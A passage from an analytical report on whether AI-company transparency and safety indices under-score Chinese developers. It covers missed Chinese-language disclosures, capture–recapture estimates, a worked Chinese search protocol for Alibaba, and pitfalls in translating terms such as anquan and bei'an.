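| 46 (same as Anthropic) | 43% | 30% |

For Alibaba's true score to equal the mean, the team would have to have missed 36% of the company's qualifying disclosures, or about 15 points. For DeepSeek, it would have to have missed 21%, or about nine points. Correcting both scores would also raise the mean. For both companies to match the new mean of 42.8, the team would have to have missed 39% of Alibaba's qualifying disclosures and 25% of DeepSeek's.

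These figures are bounds rather than estimates of what the team missed, because they assume that nobody on the team read Chinese. In fact, a Chinese-speaking author annotated the relevant indicators when the material was not in English. If this author's work allowed the team to find half of the qualifying disclosures made only in Chinese, then 72% of Alibaba's qualifying disclosures and 43% of DeepSeek's would have to exist only in Chinese for each company's true score to equal the mean. Shares that high are hard to believe, because both companies publish most of their technical material in English. Missed Chinese sources could more easily explain small differences, such as the one between DeepSeek and OpenAI.

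Any missed documents are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the index. When Wan and colleagues compared their own search with that of an AI agent, the agent found more than the team on 14 of Alibaba's downstream indicators, which cover a model's use after release. On the upstream indicators, which cover data, labor and computing power, the agent found more on at most one indicator for any company. According to the team, this is because upstream information requires a close reading of a few long documents, while the rest is scattered over many pages. Chinese terms of service, user notices and company policies are similarly scattered. An estimate should therefore use a separate recall rate for each part of the index.

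This calculation isn't possible for the Safety Index, but one extra grade point in one of its six domains (a C instead of a D, say) raises the overall score by a sixth of a point. Z.ai would need about 2.6 extra grade points to match Meta, and finding a few important documents could conceivably add that many. It would need 6.8 to match Google DeepMind, an average of more than one per domain. Better searching could plausibly change the order in the middle of the table, but it is very unlikely to put a Chinese company in the top three.

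### Zero, or a range

An index could report a range of scores instead of entering a zero whenever a search finds nothing. If a company has s confirmed points and u indicators on which the team found nothing but could not confirm that nothing exists, its true score lies between s and s + u. Entering zeros for those indicators gives the company s, the lowest score in the range.

A range can be too wide to be useful. Alibaba has 26 points and 74 zeros, so its range would run from 26 to 100 if the team could confirm none of the zeros. Some zeros are settled, though, such as the one for DeepSeek's statements about how it acquires its data.

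An estimate of recall can narrow the range further, since the true score is roughly the observed score divided by overall recall. Suppose, for illustration, that the team found between 80% and 100% of what each Chinese company had disclosed. Alibaba's score would lie between 26 and 32.5, and DeepSeek's between 32 and 40. Alibaba might be ahead of Meta (31) but not OpenAI (35). DeepSeek might be ahead of both OpenAI and Amazon (39), but not Google (41) or Anthropic (46). Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Google wrote their own reports, so their scores need little adjustment for missed documents. A fair table would also give ranges for Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney, which did not write their own reports.

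Giving a company zero when researchers cannot find a document can be defended, because disclosure is meant to inform the public, and a document that experienced researchers cannot find does not inform many people. A zero also gives companies a reason to correct the draft, while a range of possible scores could make a silent company look better than one that admits to having no policy. This argument is weaker when the document is easy to find in Chinese, because the document then informs the Chinese public and the zero measures how open the company is to readers of English. An index can reasonably measure that, but its publisher should state it.

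The 2025 Agent Index defines "None found" more strictly in its instructions for annotators than in its main text. Under the instructions, annotators were to use the label only when they were confident that the information did not exist, and to write "UNSURE" if it might exist somewhere. Readers cannot tell which meaning a given entry carries. This affects many entries, since 135 of the 240 safety fields have no public information. The 2024 edition recorded "None" or "Unknown" when no information was available.

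The Safety Index let its experts decide how to treat missing information, and they disagreed. In the governance and accountability domain, some found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, although the experts cited a documented case of retaliation there. A company about which little is known can therefore score lower than one with a known failing, and more complete sources could raise or lower its score.

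### Indicators that translation cannot repair

Perfect searching in both languages would bring r_E and r_C to 1, and each company would get its full T points. But T depends on the indicators, so a company that publishes a great deal can still have a low T if the indicators mainly cover things that companies elsewhere do.

The clearest example is the Information Sharing domain of the 2026 Safety Index. Half of its ten indicators come under "voluntary cooperation". They ask whether a company has:

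- reported to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which companies describe how they manage safety and governance;
- signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act;
- kept to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, under which companies promise to develop safety frameworks;
- returned the Future of Life Institute's own survey;
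- endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organized, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.

China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU, and the domain has no indicator for China's own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. In the safety frameworks domain, however, the experts gave some credit for signing safety commitments. The institute also told them that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they face different regulatory expectations and engage with policy differently.

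The possible effect on the overall score is modest. If the experts weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, these five would make up half of the domain's score and a twelfth of the overall score. Going from the lowest to the highest possible marks on all five would then add at most 0.36 points on the 4.3-point scale. Z.ai is 0.44 points behind Meta and 1.13 behind Google DeepMind, so even full marks would not close either gap. The experts could choose other weights, but they would have had to weight these indicators heavily to change the overall picture.

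There are good reasons to keep at least some of these indicators. Chinese companies can take part, as Zhipu, now Z.ai, did when it signed the Seoul commitments and returned the institute's survey. The indicators also show differences among Western companies. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI and Mistral did not return the survey. People all over the world use Chinese models, so they have an interest in whether the makers accept international commitments. Signatures are easy to check and rarely require a search in Chinese. The institute also keeps most indicators the same between editions so that readers can follow a company's progress, and dropping several at once would break that comparison.

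These reasons are stronger for the G7, EU and Seoul indicators than for the survey and the statement. A company that ignores the survey may still publish the same information elsewhere, and one that declines to endorse the statement has taken a position on policy without withholding any information. The institute could report these two indicators separately and add the Chinese commitments to the other three. It could also publish the domain grade with and without the voluntary schemes, so that readers can see how much the schemes affect it.

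The same problem can arise in less obvious places. In the 2025 Agent Index, only one of the five Chinese products has an entry in the field for compliance with existing standards. The annotators' guide names several international, American and European standards and laws, but no Chinese ones. A Chinese company might follow GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for the security of generative AI services, which the Future of Life Institute describes as a de facto benchmark for compliance. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese developers may comply with standards without publicly documenting it.

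The Transparency Index is less exposed because most of its indicators cover a practice without naming a scheme. One, for example, covers a developer's commitments to governments, which could include the Chinese government. But dialogue with companies in earlier editions influenced some changes to the indicators, and none of the companies scored in those editions was Chinese. It is unclear whether Chinese developers would have suggested different indicators.

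## What searching in Chinese recovers

The estimates above depend on the share of Chinese-only disclosures that an index team finds, which nobody has measured directly. To measure it, a team would have to search for the same documents once in English and once in Chinese, keeping everything else equal. None of the three indices includes such a test. The Transparency Index comes closest, because its team searched for the same information in two ways and counted the differences.

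### Two searches for the same six companies

For the six companies that did not write their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched company websites, GitHub pages, model cards, research papers and reports to regulators for information on each indicator. A Chinese-speaking author annotated the non-English material for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching for both companies in case English Google queries had missed something.

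The AI agent worked in parallel. For each indicator, it received the definition, the scoring criteria and an example of a good disclosure. It could then run up to ten web searches, limited to sites the team had listed for the company, and open any PDFs it found. It returned a score of 0 or 1 with its evidence and reasons. The team ignored the scores and checked the evidence by hand, since some of it only looked relevant.

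The agent's prompt is in English and does not mention other languages. The agent could presumably read Chinese pages, but Wan and colleagues do not report whether it ever searched in Chinese. They give the company's own website and its pages on Hugging Face and GitHub as examples of permitted sites, but do not mention WeChat or ModelScope.

Team members then compared the findings for each indicator and recorded whether the people had found more, the agent had found more, or both had found much the same information.

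| Company | Indicators on which people found more | Of these, upstream | Indicators on which the agent found more | Of these, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 16 | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 2 | 13 | 10 |
| Mistral | 6 | 0 | 17 | 12 |
| xAI | 4 | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Midjourney | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Mean | 8 | 2.8 | 13 | 8.7 |

People beat the agent on an average of 12.5 indicators for the two Chinese companies and 5.75 for the other four. The Chinese speaker probably doesn't account for all of this difference, because almost half of the indicators for Alibaba and DeepSeek (12 of 25) are upstream ones, which both companies cover mainly in long technical reports in English. The other four had disclosed very little upstream information that anyone could miss. Mistral and Midjourney scored no upstream points, and Anthropic and xAI scored at most three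 out of 34. Without the upstream indicators, the averages are 6.5 for the Chinese companies and 4.5 for the others. That gap of two indicators could come from the Chinese speaker's work, but with only two Chinese companies it could also be chance.

The agent's additions are also hard to interpret. It made 14 downstream additions for Alibaba, the most for any company, and American companies outscore the others on downstream topics. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may be partly because English queries are worse at finding such information. However, the agent also found more on 12 downstream indicators for Mistral and ten for Anthropic, so language cannot be the whole explanation.

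Finding more information also did not always raise the score. Even after the team merged both sets of findings, Alibaba had at most ten of the 36 downstream points, so the agent's extra information must have added no points on at least four of those 14 indicators, and probably on more. Counting the documents that a Chinese search adds will therefore overestimate its effect on the score.

None of the figures in the table measures what searching in Chinese adds, because the experiment included no English-only search for comparison. The people had a Chinese speaker, and the agent was free to use Chinese sources.

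The team could have produced that figure by scoring Alibaba and DeepSeek both before and after the Chinese speaker's extra round and publishing both scores. For a future edition, it could also run the agent twice, once with English queries and once with Chinese queries. At ten queries per indicator, this would take at most 2,000 queries per company. A current model would probably search better than Claude 4, which came out in May 2025.

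### Estimating what both searches missed

Two searches can also give an estimate of how much neither found. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a fifth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish.

For documents, let n1 be the number that the first search finds, n2 the number that the second finds, and m the number that both find. The share of the second search's documents that the first had also found, m ÷ n2, is an estimate of the first search's recall, n1 ÷ N, where N is the total number of documents. Rearranging gives:

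N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

In a made-up example, one search finds 30 documents, another finds 24, and 18 appear in both. The estimated total, N, is then 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. The two searches together find 36 different documents, so about four appear in neither. The first search has a recall of 75% and the second 60%.

A quicker way to estimate the number of documents that both searches missed is to multiply the number that only the first found by the number that only the second found, then divide by m, the number that both found. Here that is 12 × 6 ÷ 18 = 4. The Transparency Index's published counts do not include m. For Alibaba, people found more on 16 indicators and the agent found more on 16, so the numerator would be 256. The other 68 indicators include those on which both searches found the same information, which belong in m, and presumably those on which both found nothing, which do not. The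 paper does not separate the two.

If both searches had found the same information on 50 of the 68 indicators, there would be an estimated five or so indicators with information that neither search found. If they had found the same information on only 25, the estimate would be about ten. These figures are only illustrations, because the overlaps are hypothetical and because "found more" can mean that the other search had found part of the same information. The team could replace them with a real estimate by publishing how the 68 divide between the searches.

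The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a document found in one is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. Searches for company documents rarely meet this condition, because some documents are easy for everyone to find. Suppose a company has 20 prominent documents that every search finds and 50 obscure ones that each search has a 20% chance of finding. Each search will find about 30 documents, and about 22 of them will appear in both. The formula then estimates a total of 41 documents instead of 70, because the large overlap makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

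For example, *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) tested four methods of identifying AI papers on 72.6 million publications. Two of the methods were a keyword search and a classifier (a model that sorts papers by topic) trained on papers that experts had labeled. Each returned roughly 2.5 to 2.7 million papers, and the classifier identified 55% of the papers from the keyword search. With these figures, the formula gives a total of 4.9 million AI papers.

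The citation groups and the classifier overlapped much more, at 70%, and this pair gives an estimate of only 3.9 million papers, fewer than the five million that the four methods together had identified. The estimate is probably so low because the researchers used an earlier version of the classifier to decide which citation groups were about AI, so the two methods tended to agree. The five million certainly includes some papers that are not about AI, so the true total is unknown.

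Comparing an English search with a Chinese one can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose a company has published 20 documents only in English, 20 only in Chinese and ten in both languages. If each search finds everything in its own language, each returns 30 documents, ten of them shared, so the formula gives 90 (30 × 30 ÷ 10) when there are 50. An index team should therefore use two searches that each cover both languages, done by different people or tools, and make a separate estimate for the documents that exist only in Chinese, since these are the ones in question.

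A simpler check is to count how many documents from a known list a search finds. Schoeberl and colleagues did this with papers from the leading AI conferences, nearly all of which should count as AI research. Their keyword search used 104 English and 35 Chinese terms that researchers had chosen by hand, and it found only half of the papers. The classifier found 81%.

### AI papers with and without Chinese sources

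People who count scientific papers have compared results with and without a Chinese-language source, which the index teams have not done. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, combined CNKI with five mostly English-language sources in one database. Its *Counting AI Research* compares the number of AI papers with and without CNKI, because including it can change the results.

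How much a Chinese-language search recovers depends heavily on who wrote the papers. In a 2021 study of China's security forces, CSET found that 93% of their published AI research was in Chinese. A CSET follow-up on individual institutions between 2010 and 2020 found that two military bodies important to the army's AI work, the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, had published AI papers in CNKI but none in the other sources.

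In 2018 the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities under the industry ministry that work closely with the military, had 3,802 AI papers outside CNKI and 3,781 in it. A search that left out CNKI would have found half of these papers but only about 7% of the security forces' papers. A single correction factor for "Chinese sources" would be badly wrong for one group or the other. Companies probably vary in the same way, and so do the documents of one company, which may include technical reports for engineers abroad and notices for users in China.

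The choice of database can matter more than searching in Chinese. Of the AI papers that Schoeberl and colleagues found by keyword, 26% had a title or abstract in Chinese and 96% had one in English. At least about 85% of the papers with Chinese text therefore also had English text, so an English query could have found most of them if the database covered Chinese journals. Company policies and WeChat posts usually lack an English abstract, so an English query would help less in a search for an index.

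Adding Chinese sources also does not always make China look stronger. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* compared the center's results for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that had used Web of Science, a large commercial database. ASPI found that researchers in China had produced more of the highly cited papers on machine learning. CSET, whose data included CNKI, found the United States ahead. The two teams also used different methods to select papers, divide credit between countries and define "highly cited", so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to language. An index team that adds Chinese sources and changes its scoring rules in the same edition will also be unable to separate the effects of the two changes.

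Such comparisons have become harder to make. In late 2025, Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), a widely accessible version of CSET's figures, still described the count as covering publications in English and Chinese. The 2026 version covers only publications with an English title or abstract, and Our World in Data warns that many Chinese journals are missing from the sources. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) explains that Chinese policies have made it difficult to get data on Chinese-language publications, and asks readers of its research almanac to interpret the figures for China with particular care.

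### Why medicine and conservation reach different answers

Medical researchers have studied English-only searching for decades, because they combine the results of many trials in systematic reviews and cannot read every language. Jackson and Kuriyama checked 250 such reviews and found that 84 (34%) were limited to studies in English.

Limiting a search to English seems to do little harm in most of medicine. In one test, researchers removed the non-English publications from 59 randomly chosen reviews by Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of treatments. This meant dropping 31 studies, most of them small. In two cases a result gained or lost statistical significance, but the reviews' authors said they would have drawn the same conclusions, only with less certainty.

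*Direction and impact of language bias in meta-analyses of controlled trials* examined 50 meta-analyses. Leaving out the non-English trials changed the estimated benefit of the treatment by less than 5% in 29 of them. It made the treatment look less effective in 16 others and more effective in the remaining five. The non-English trials tended to be smaller and of lower quality, and they showed 16% larger benefits on average. Including them could therefore make a review more complete but less accurate.

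Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues (2021), in *Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications...*, reviewed the research on leaving out studies in other languages and concluded that reviewers can safely do so in most areas of medicine. Alternative medicine seems to be an exception. The GRADE Working Group (2021), which develops methods for judging medical evidence, suggests this may be because more of the studies in that field are not in English.

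Conservation researchers have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016) searched Google Scholar in 16 languages and found that 35.6% of the documents on biodiversity conservation from 2014 were not in English. *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2021) looked for studies that tested whether particular conservation measures work. It screened 419,679 papers from 326 journals and found 1,234 relevant studies in languages other than English, to add to 4,412 in English.

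The additional studies covered places and animals that the English ones had missed. Including them raised the number of map squares (two degrees of latitude by two of longitude) with at least one study by 25%. It also raised the number of bird species with evidence by 32%, but the number of amphibian species by only 5%. As in medicine, the non-English studies tended to have weaker designs.

These findings are compatible because the two fields use evidence differently. A medical review usually estimates an average effect, which a few small trials in any language hardly change unless their results are very different from the rest. The conservation researchers counted the places and species for which any evidence existed, so a single study from a place with no others adds to that count.

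An index is more like the second case, since a single document can change a score from zero to one. The reassuring results from medicine are therefore a poor argument for searching only in English. But a document adds nothing if the company has already earned the point. In 13 of the 29 Cochrane reviews with non-English publications, removing those publications did not remove any studies from the review, often because the same study had also appeared in English. Likewise, missing the Chinese version of a privacy policy makes no difference if the English version has the same content. A Chinese search raises a score only when it finds a qualifying disclosure that has no English equivalent.

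Searching in Chinese can also turn up information sooner. Amano and colleagues point out that many of the earliest papers on COVID-19 were in Chinese, and *Lessons from COVID-19 to future evidence synthesis efforts* argues against ignoring non-English research even when many scientists try to publish in English. A company may likewise announce a policy in Chinese before translating it, so an index with a fixed cutoff date could miss a disclosure that would be easy to find in English a few months later.

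Searching takes much less work for an index than in conservation, where the team screened about 340 papers for every relevant one. An index team knows which companies it is covering and has a fixed list of indicators, so it can search specifically for the information it is missing.

### A worked search: Alibaba's safety documents

Alibaba is a good example because it has many names and products, and because the two searches for the Transparency Index differed so much. Alibaba scored zero on the index's five indicators for risks, five for measures to reduce them and seven for monitoring after release. Suppose a team wants to find out whether Chinese documents would change any of these 17 zeros, and to check the three accountability indicators as well.

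The team should begin with a list of names, since Chinese pages often do not use the English ones. Six are enough for the main search:

- 阿里巴巴 (Alibaba);
- 阿里云 (Alibaba Cloud);
- 通义实验室 (Tongyi Lab, an Alibaba AI research unit);
- 通义千问 (Tongyi Qianwen, the original Chinese name of the Qwen models);
- 千问 (Qianwen, the shorter name);
- Qwen, which Chinese writers also use in Latin letters.

Legal documents may use a company's full name, such as 阿里云计算有限公司 for Alibaba Cloud, so a separate search for that name can help find terms of service.

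Companies often don't use the literal Chinese translation of an indicator's title, so the search for each topic needs the terms that appear in Chinese policies and announcements. A native speaker who knows the industry should check the search terms.

| Chinese terms | Meaning | What they may help to find |
|---|---|---|
| 风险评估, 安全评估 | Risk assessment; safety or security assessment | Risks considered and tests before release |
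| 红队测试, 对抗测试 | Red team testing; adversarial testing | Tests of risks and of protective measures |
| 第三方评测 | Third-party evaluation | Outside testing |
| 安全对齐, 安全护栏 | Safety alignment; safety guardrails | Measures to reduce risks |
| 漏洞奖励, 漏洞披露 | Rewards for vulnerabilities; disclosure of vulnerabilities | Bug bounty and rules for reporting flaws |
| 安全事件, 应急响应 | Security incident; emergency response | Procedures for reporting incidents |
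| 用户反馈, 投诉 | User feedback; complaints | Feedback channels and summaries |
| 科技伦理委员会 | Science and technology ethics committee | Oversight before release |
| 举报人保护 | Whistleblower protection | Whistleblower policy |
| 安全承诺 | Safety commitments | Commitments to governments |

Combining the six names with the 16 terms gives 96 queries. At two minutes each, one person could run them all in a single search engine in just over three hours. Some results will be about Alibaba's shopping sites or its ordinary cloud security, so the searcher has to check that a document applies to the AI models before counting it.

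General search engines cover only part of the material, so the team should also go through the main channels one by one:

1. The Chinese terms, privacy policies and help pages for Qwen and Alibaba Cloud.
2. Model descriptions on ModelScope, compared with those on Hugging Face.
3. WeChat accounts belonging to Alibaba and its research units, searched from inside the app.
4. White papers and annual sustainability reports.
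5. Baidu and one international search engine, for anything that the other channels have missed.

An AI agent can run many of the same queries, but the team should tell it which language to use. In Ong and Vikati's tests of software recommendations, models rarely named Chinese vendors unless the question was in Chinese. The Transparency Index's prompt would need only a short addition telling the agent to use Chinese terms in five of its ten queries and to include Chinese platforms.

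To find out what the Chinese search adds, the team needs an English search of the same size for the same 20 indicators. It should do the English search first for half of the indicators and the Chinese search first for the other half. Otherwise, whichever search comes second will benefit from what the team has already learned about the company. The team can then publish separate scores for the English search, the Chinese search and both together.

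For each query, the searcher should record the date, search engine, language and number of new documents. For each document, the searcher should record the title, date, issuing company, relevant passage in the original Chinese and the indicator it might satisfy, and note whether an English version exists and matches the Chinese. A page that does not load should be recorded as "could not open", because "none found" would suggest that the searcher had looked at it.

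The team should archive each document as soon as a searcher finds it. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can give readers a public copy, but it does not capture every page well, so the team should also keep a PDF and a screenshot, with the date and the original link. The team should save both language versions of terms of service on the same day, because companies can update them at different times.

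Before relying on the results, the team can test the search with documents it already knows, such as the WeChat post on China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that Staufer and colleagues cite. If searching for 安全承诺 does not find the post, the team is probably not reaching WeChat properly, and an empty result for Alibaba there would mean very little.

A stopping rule is mainly useful after the 96 queries, because the documents will contain new names, committees and policy titles that can each lead to further queries. One reasonable rule is to stop after 40 follow-up queries in a row produce no new qualifying disclosure. If each query still had a 7.5% chance of finding one, 40 straight failures would happen only about 4% of the time (0.925 to the power of 40). The queries should alternate between channels, because 40 failures in one search engine could mean that it does not cover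 the right pages.

A second person should then repeat part of the search without seeing the first person's results. If the two find mostly the same Chinese-only documents, the team can use capture–recapture to estimate the minimum number that both missed. If the second person finds several qualifying disclosures that the first missed, the team should keep searching, even if the first person had met the stopping rule.

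## Errors of translation and classification

A team can find the right Chinese document and still score it wrongly. A translator may choose an English word that suggests something the original does not. A coder, who decides which indicator a document satisfies, may translate a title correctly but then give credit for something the document does not do. Better searching does not prevent these mistakes, which can raise a company's score as easily as lower it.

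### Three passages about anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". AI researchers writing in English usually use "safety" for the harm a model might do and "security" for protection against attackers. In company documents, anquan often refers instead to the filtering of illegal or offensive content.

Suppose an index gives a company a point for a "safety evaluation", meaning that the company has tested its model for harmful behavior and published the results. The table shows how the choice of English word could affect whether the company gets that point.

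| Chinese | Where it appears | Possible English readings | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 内容安全 | A Z.ai tool for developers | Content safety; content security; content moderation | "Content safety" might earn the point by mistake. The other two would not. |
| 安全审核说明 | Z.ai's user agreement of June 2024 | Safety review statement; security audit statement; content moderation rules | "Safety review" might earn the point, and "security audit" might earn another for outside testing. "Moderation rules" would earn neither. |
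| 提升人工智能技术的安全性 | The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative | Improve the safety of AI technology; improve its security | No point under either reading, because the sentence reports no test. |

The context makes the first case clear. According to Z.ai's page about the tool, it detects pornographic, violent and illegal material in text, images, audio and video, and developers send their requests to an address ending in "moderations". Other companies' English is less helpful. Tencent Cloud's *Content security* uses "security" for a similar filter. *AI Content Safety*, a glossary entry from Higress, which makes software that manages traffic to AI models, uses "safety" and gives blocking politically sensitive words as an example. Alibaba's English guide for Qwen Cloud, *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*, calls its automatic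 filter a "built-in safety system".

The second case, a Z.ai document whose web address ends in "securityaudit", is easier to get wrong. In English, a security audit is normally an inspection of a company's systems, often by outsiders. But the user agreement tells customers to follow the document, which would make little sense if it were an audit report. Z.ai's Chinese documentation, Zhipu AI's *智谱AI开放文档*, includes a page with the same address ending that explains how the company reviews content. The document is therefore almost certainly a set of moderation rules.

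Translating 安全 with the same English word every time would not work either. The official English version of the third text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts "equal emphasis on development and security", and "security" is the natural word in a statement about relations between countries. The Chinese version also mentions 社会安全, roughly "public safety". A literal translation would be "social security", which many English speakers would take to mean pensions and benefits.

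Even a correct translation can leave the scope of a test unclear. The phrase 安全评估 can mean "safety assessment" or "security assessment", because 安全 (anquan) covers both. CSET translated the national standard for generative AI services as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and the title uses both "Cybersecurity" and "Safety" where the Chinese uses anquan twice. CSET also translated the standard's 2024 forerunner, which lists more than 30 safety risks. Some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, are familiar abroad, while others concern answers about China's political system and history. The forerunner also requires a supply chain security assessment of the hardware.

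The Safety Index's indicator on dangerous capabilities covers different risks, such as cyberattacks and autonomous replication (a model copying itself without human help). A company that reports completing a 安全评估 may deserve credit for testing in general, but a coder would need to see the list of tests before giving it credit for that indicator.

### Filings, commitments and standards

Translators render bei'an (备案) as "filing", "registration" or, less accurately, "license". "Filing" suggests only that the company submitted something, while "registration" suggests a place on an official list. "License" implies that an authority examined the product and gave permission, which a coder might count as outside testing. Chinese has separate words for registration (登记) and for a license or permit (许可), so a coder can check which term the original uses.

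Z.ai's documentation has a page titled 模型备案, with "filing" in its web address. The AI Agent Index's *AutoGLM* entry calls the same kind of procedure "Algorithm Registration" and "Model Registration". It also gives two numbers labeled "Network Information Registration No." The label is probably a literal translation of 网信算备, the prefix of Chinese algorithm filing numbers, in which 网信 stands for the Cyberspace Administration. An English reader would be unlikely to guess that the label refers to an algorithm or to that regulator.

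The choice affects a published result because the AutoGLM entry lists only these filings under compliance with existing standards, a field that is empty for the other four Chinese products. The field's definition includes "relevant laws", so a filing can reasonably count. But the other four developers have probably filed too if they offer a chatbot to the public in China. If filings count, the team should check the official lists for all five companies, so that Z.ai doesn't get credit only because it has a convenient page.

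Words for promises and duties cause smaller problems. The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* uses both "self-regulation" and "self-discipline", probably for the same Chinese word, 自律. "Self-regulation" is the normal English term for an industry setting its own rules. A coder applying the Transparency Index, which covers commitments to governments, would also have to decide whether a promise made through an industry alliance qualifies.

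The word 应当 can mean "should" in everyday Chinese but expresses a duty in legislation. CSET's translation of a draft AI law uses "shall (应当)" so that readers can see the original. A researcher who saw only "should" might classify a legal requirement as advice.

"Standard" and "framework" can also refer to documents with different authors and different force. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued standards, technical documents and guidelines. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported on a committee guideline that describes itself as a "principle-based and reference technical document". AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the committee's own safety framework as *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024). A developer that says it follows this framework (框架) has adopted the committee's guidance, which is different from publishing a safety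 framework of its own.

### Does Z.ai have a safety framework?

Two of the indices appear to contradict each other about Z.ai. In February 2026, Staufer and colleagues reported that Z.ai was the only Chinese developer in the Agent Index with a published safety or trust framework. In July, the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index said that Z.ai "has no published framework".

The Agent Index's public data list two documents that it counted for AutoGLM, a "Self-Discipline Principles Statement" and a page called "Content Safety", both from Z.ai's platform for developers. The titles match pages in Z.ai's Chinese documentation, where each has a short description. The statement, 自律性原则声明, describes a company that aims to promote the common well-being of humanity, does AI research, stays neutral on technology and encourages reasonable uses of AI. The other page, 内容安全, covers the content review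 mechanism discussed above. Neither description mentions severe risks, tests of the model or a threshold at which Z.ai would withhold it.

In the Agent Index, a framework can be either a company's policy for severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or "companywide safety documentation". A statement of principles can qualify as companywide documentation. The content page fits less well because it explains one feature of a platform.

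The Safety Index looks for a plan to manage the risks of the most advanced models. Its four indicators ask whether a company:

- identifies risks systematically, for example through red teaming;
- sets measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses;
- has measures to contain and reduce the risks, with continuous monitoring;
- makes clear who is responsible for each risk and provides independent oversight.

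A general statement of principles would meet few of these requirements, if any.

The two indices conflict because they use different definitions. Z.ai has published principles and moderation rules, which satisfy the wider definition, but the Safety Index team found no risk management plan that would satisfy the narrower one. The difference in dates does not explain the conflict. The Agent Index stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2025, and the Safety Index on June 3, 2026, so Z.ai could in theory have withdrawn the documents in between. But Z.ai's documentation lists both documents alongside pages for GLM-5, a model released after the first cutoff. An inability to read Chinese does not explain the conflict either, because two native speakers reviewed the Agent Index's coverage of safety frameworks.

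It is less clear how firmly the Future of Life Institute established that there was no such plan. Z.ai returned the institute's survey, which has nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, so it had a chance to mention a plan. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not return the survey, yet the institute uses the same sentence about all three companies. "None found" would be more accurate for those two unless the institute had other confirmation.

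The wider definition also creates a problem within the Agent Index. If Z.ai's page on content moderation helps it qualify, Alibaba could claim similar credit for Qwen Cloud's guide, provided the guide was online by the end of 2025. That would raise the number of Chinese developers with a framework from one to two out of five. Under the narrower definition, Z.ai would lose its credit and the number would fall to zero. Some Western documents, including Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, would also need another look. A fair comparison can use either definition as long as it applies the same one to every company.

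The definition has little effect on Z.ai's overall rank in the Safety Index. The experts gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks despite the missing document. According to the institute, the rating largely reflects China's regulatory environment. Raising the grade to Meta's C- would add about 0.17 points to Z.ai's overall score, too little to catch up with Meta.

Later news does not resolve the disagreement, because it describes a priority in an internal letter rather than a published framework. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reported in July that Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, had named "extreme safety governance" as one of four technical priorities. The English could mean very strict safety rules or rules for extreme risks, and only the original would show which.

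### What translation tools get wrong

AI tools can now translate a long Chinese policy into readable English in seconds, but some errors are harder to notice when the English reads well. Tencent Cloud's page is labeled as AI-translated, and most of it is easy to follow. On that page, a "security policy" consists of a moderation model and keywords. English readers would expect the term to mean a company's rules for protecting its systems, but here it means a setting for a content filter. A coder who searched the translation for "security policy" could credit the wrong indicator.

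Product names cause a different kind of error. Qwen Cloud's guide lists an error message for images that do not comply with "green network verification". The phrase probably comes from 绿网 ("green net"), an older name for Alibaba's content moderation service. A reader who doesn't know this might think the message was about energy use, which the Transparency Index also covers.

Automatic summaries can introduce errors before anyone reads the translation. AGORA's entry for *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) says that its summary is machine-generated and that an editor has not yet reviewed it. The entry attributes the document to the Chinese central government. The safety governance framework comes from the same standards committee, but its AGORA entry attributes it to an authority that the database does not track by name.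 A team that sorted documents by issuing body would put these two in different groups, even if the translations were entirely correct.

Human translations vary in how much they have been checked. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) names the people who edited and contributed to the translation, which Concordia AI organized, but notes that DigiChina did not check it for accuracy. An index team should record who worked on each translation and what checking it had.

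AI tools can also check people's work. Staufer and colleagues had GPT-5.2 search for primary sources on each entry in the Agent Index, propose a corrected version with links, and rate its own confidence. A person then compared the two versions and checked every source. The paper does not report how many entries changed, so readers cannot tell from it how much the tool or the human check added.

The instructions also had two weaknesses for Chinese material. They did not require the model to quote the original wording, which would have made doubtful translations easier to spot. They also told it to leave out general company information unless it was relevant to the field, although the framework field was meant to include company-wide documents.

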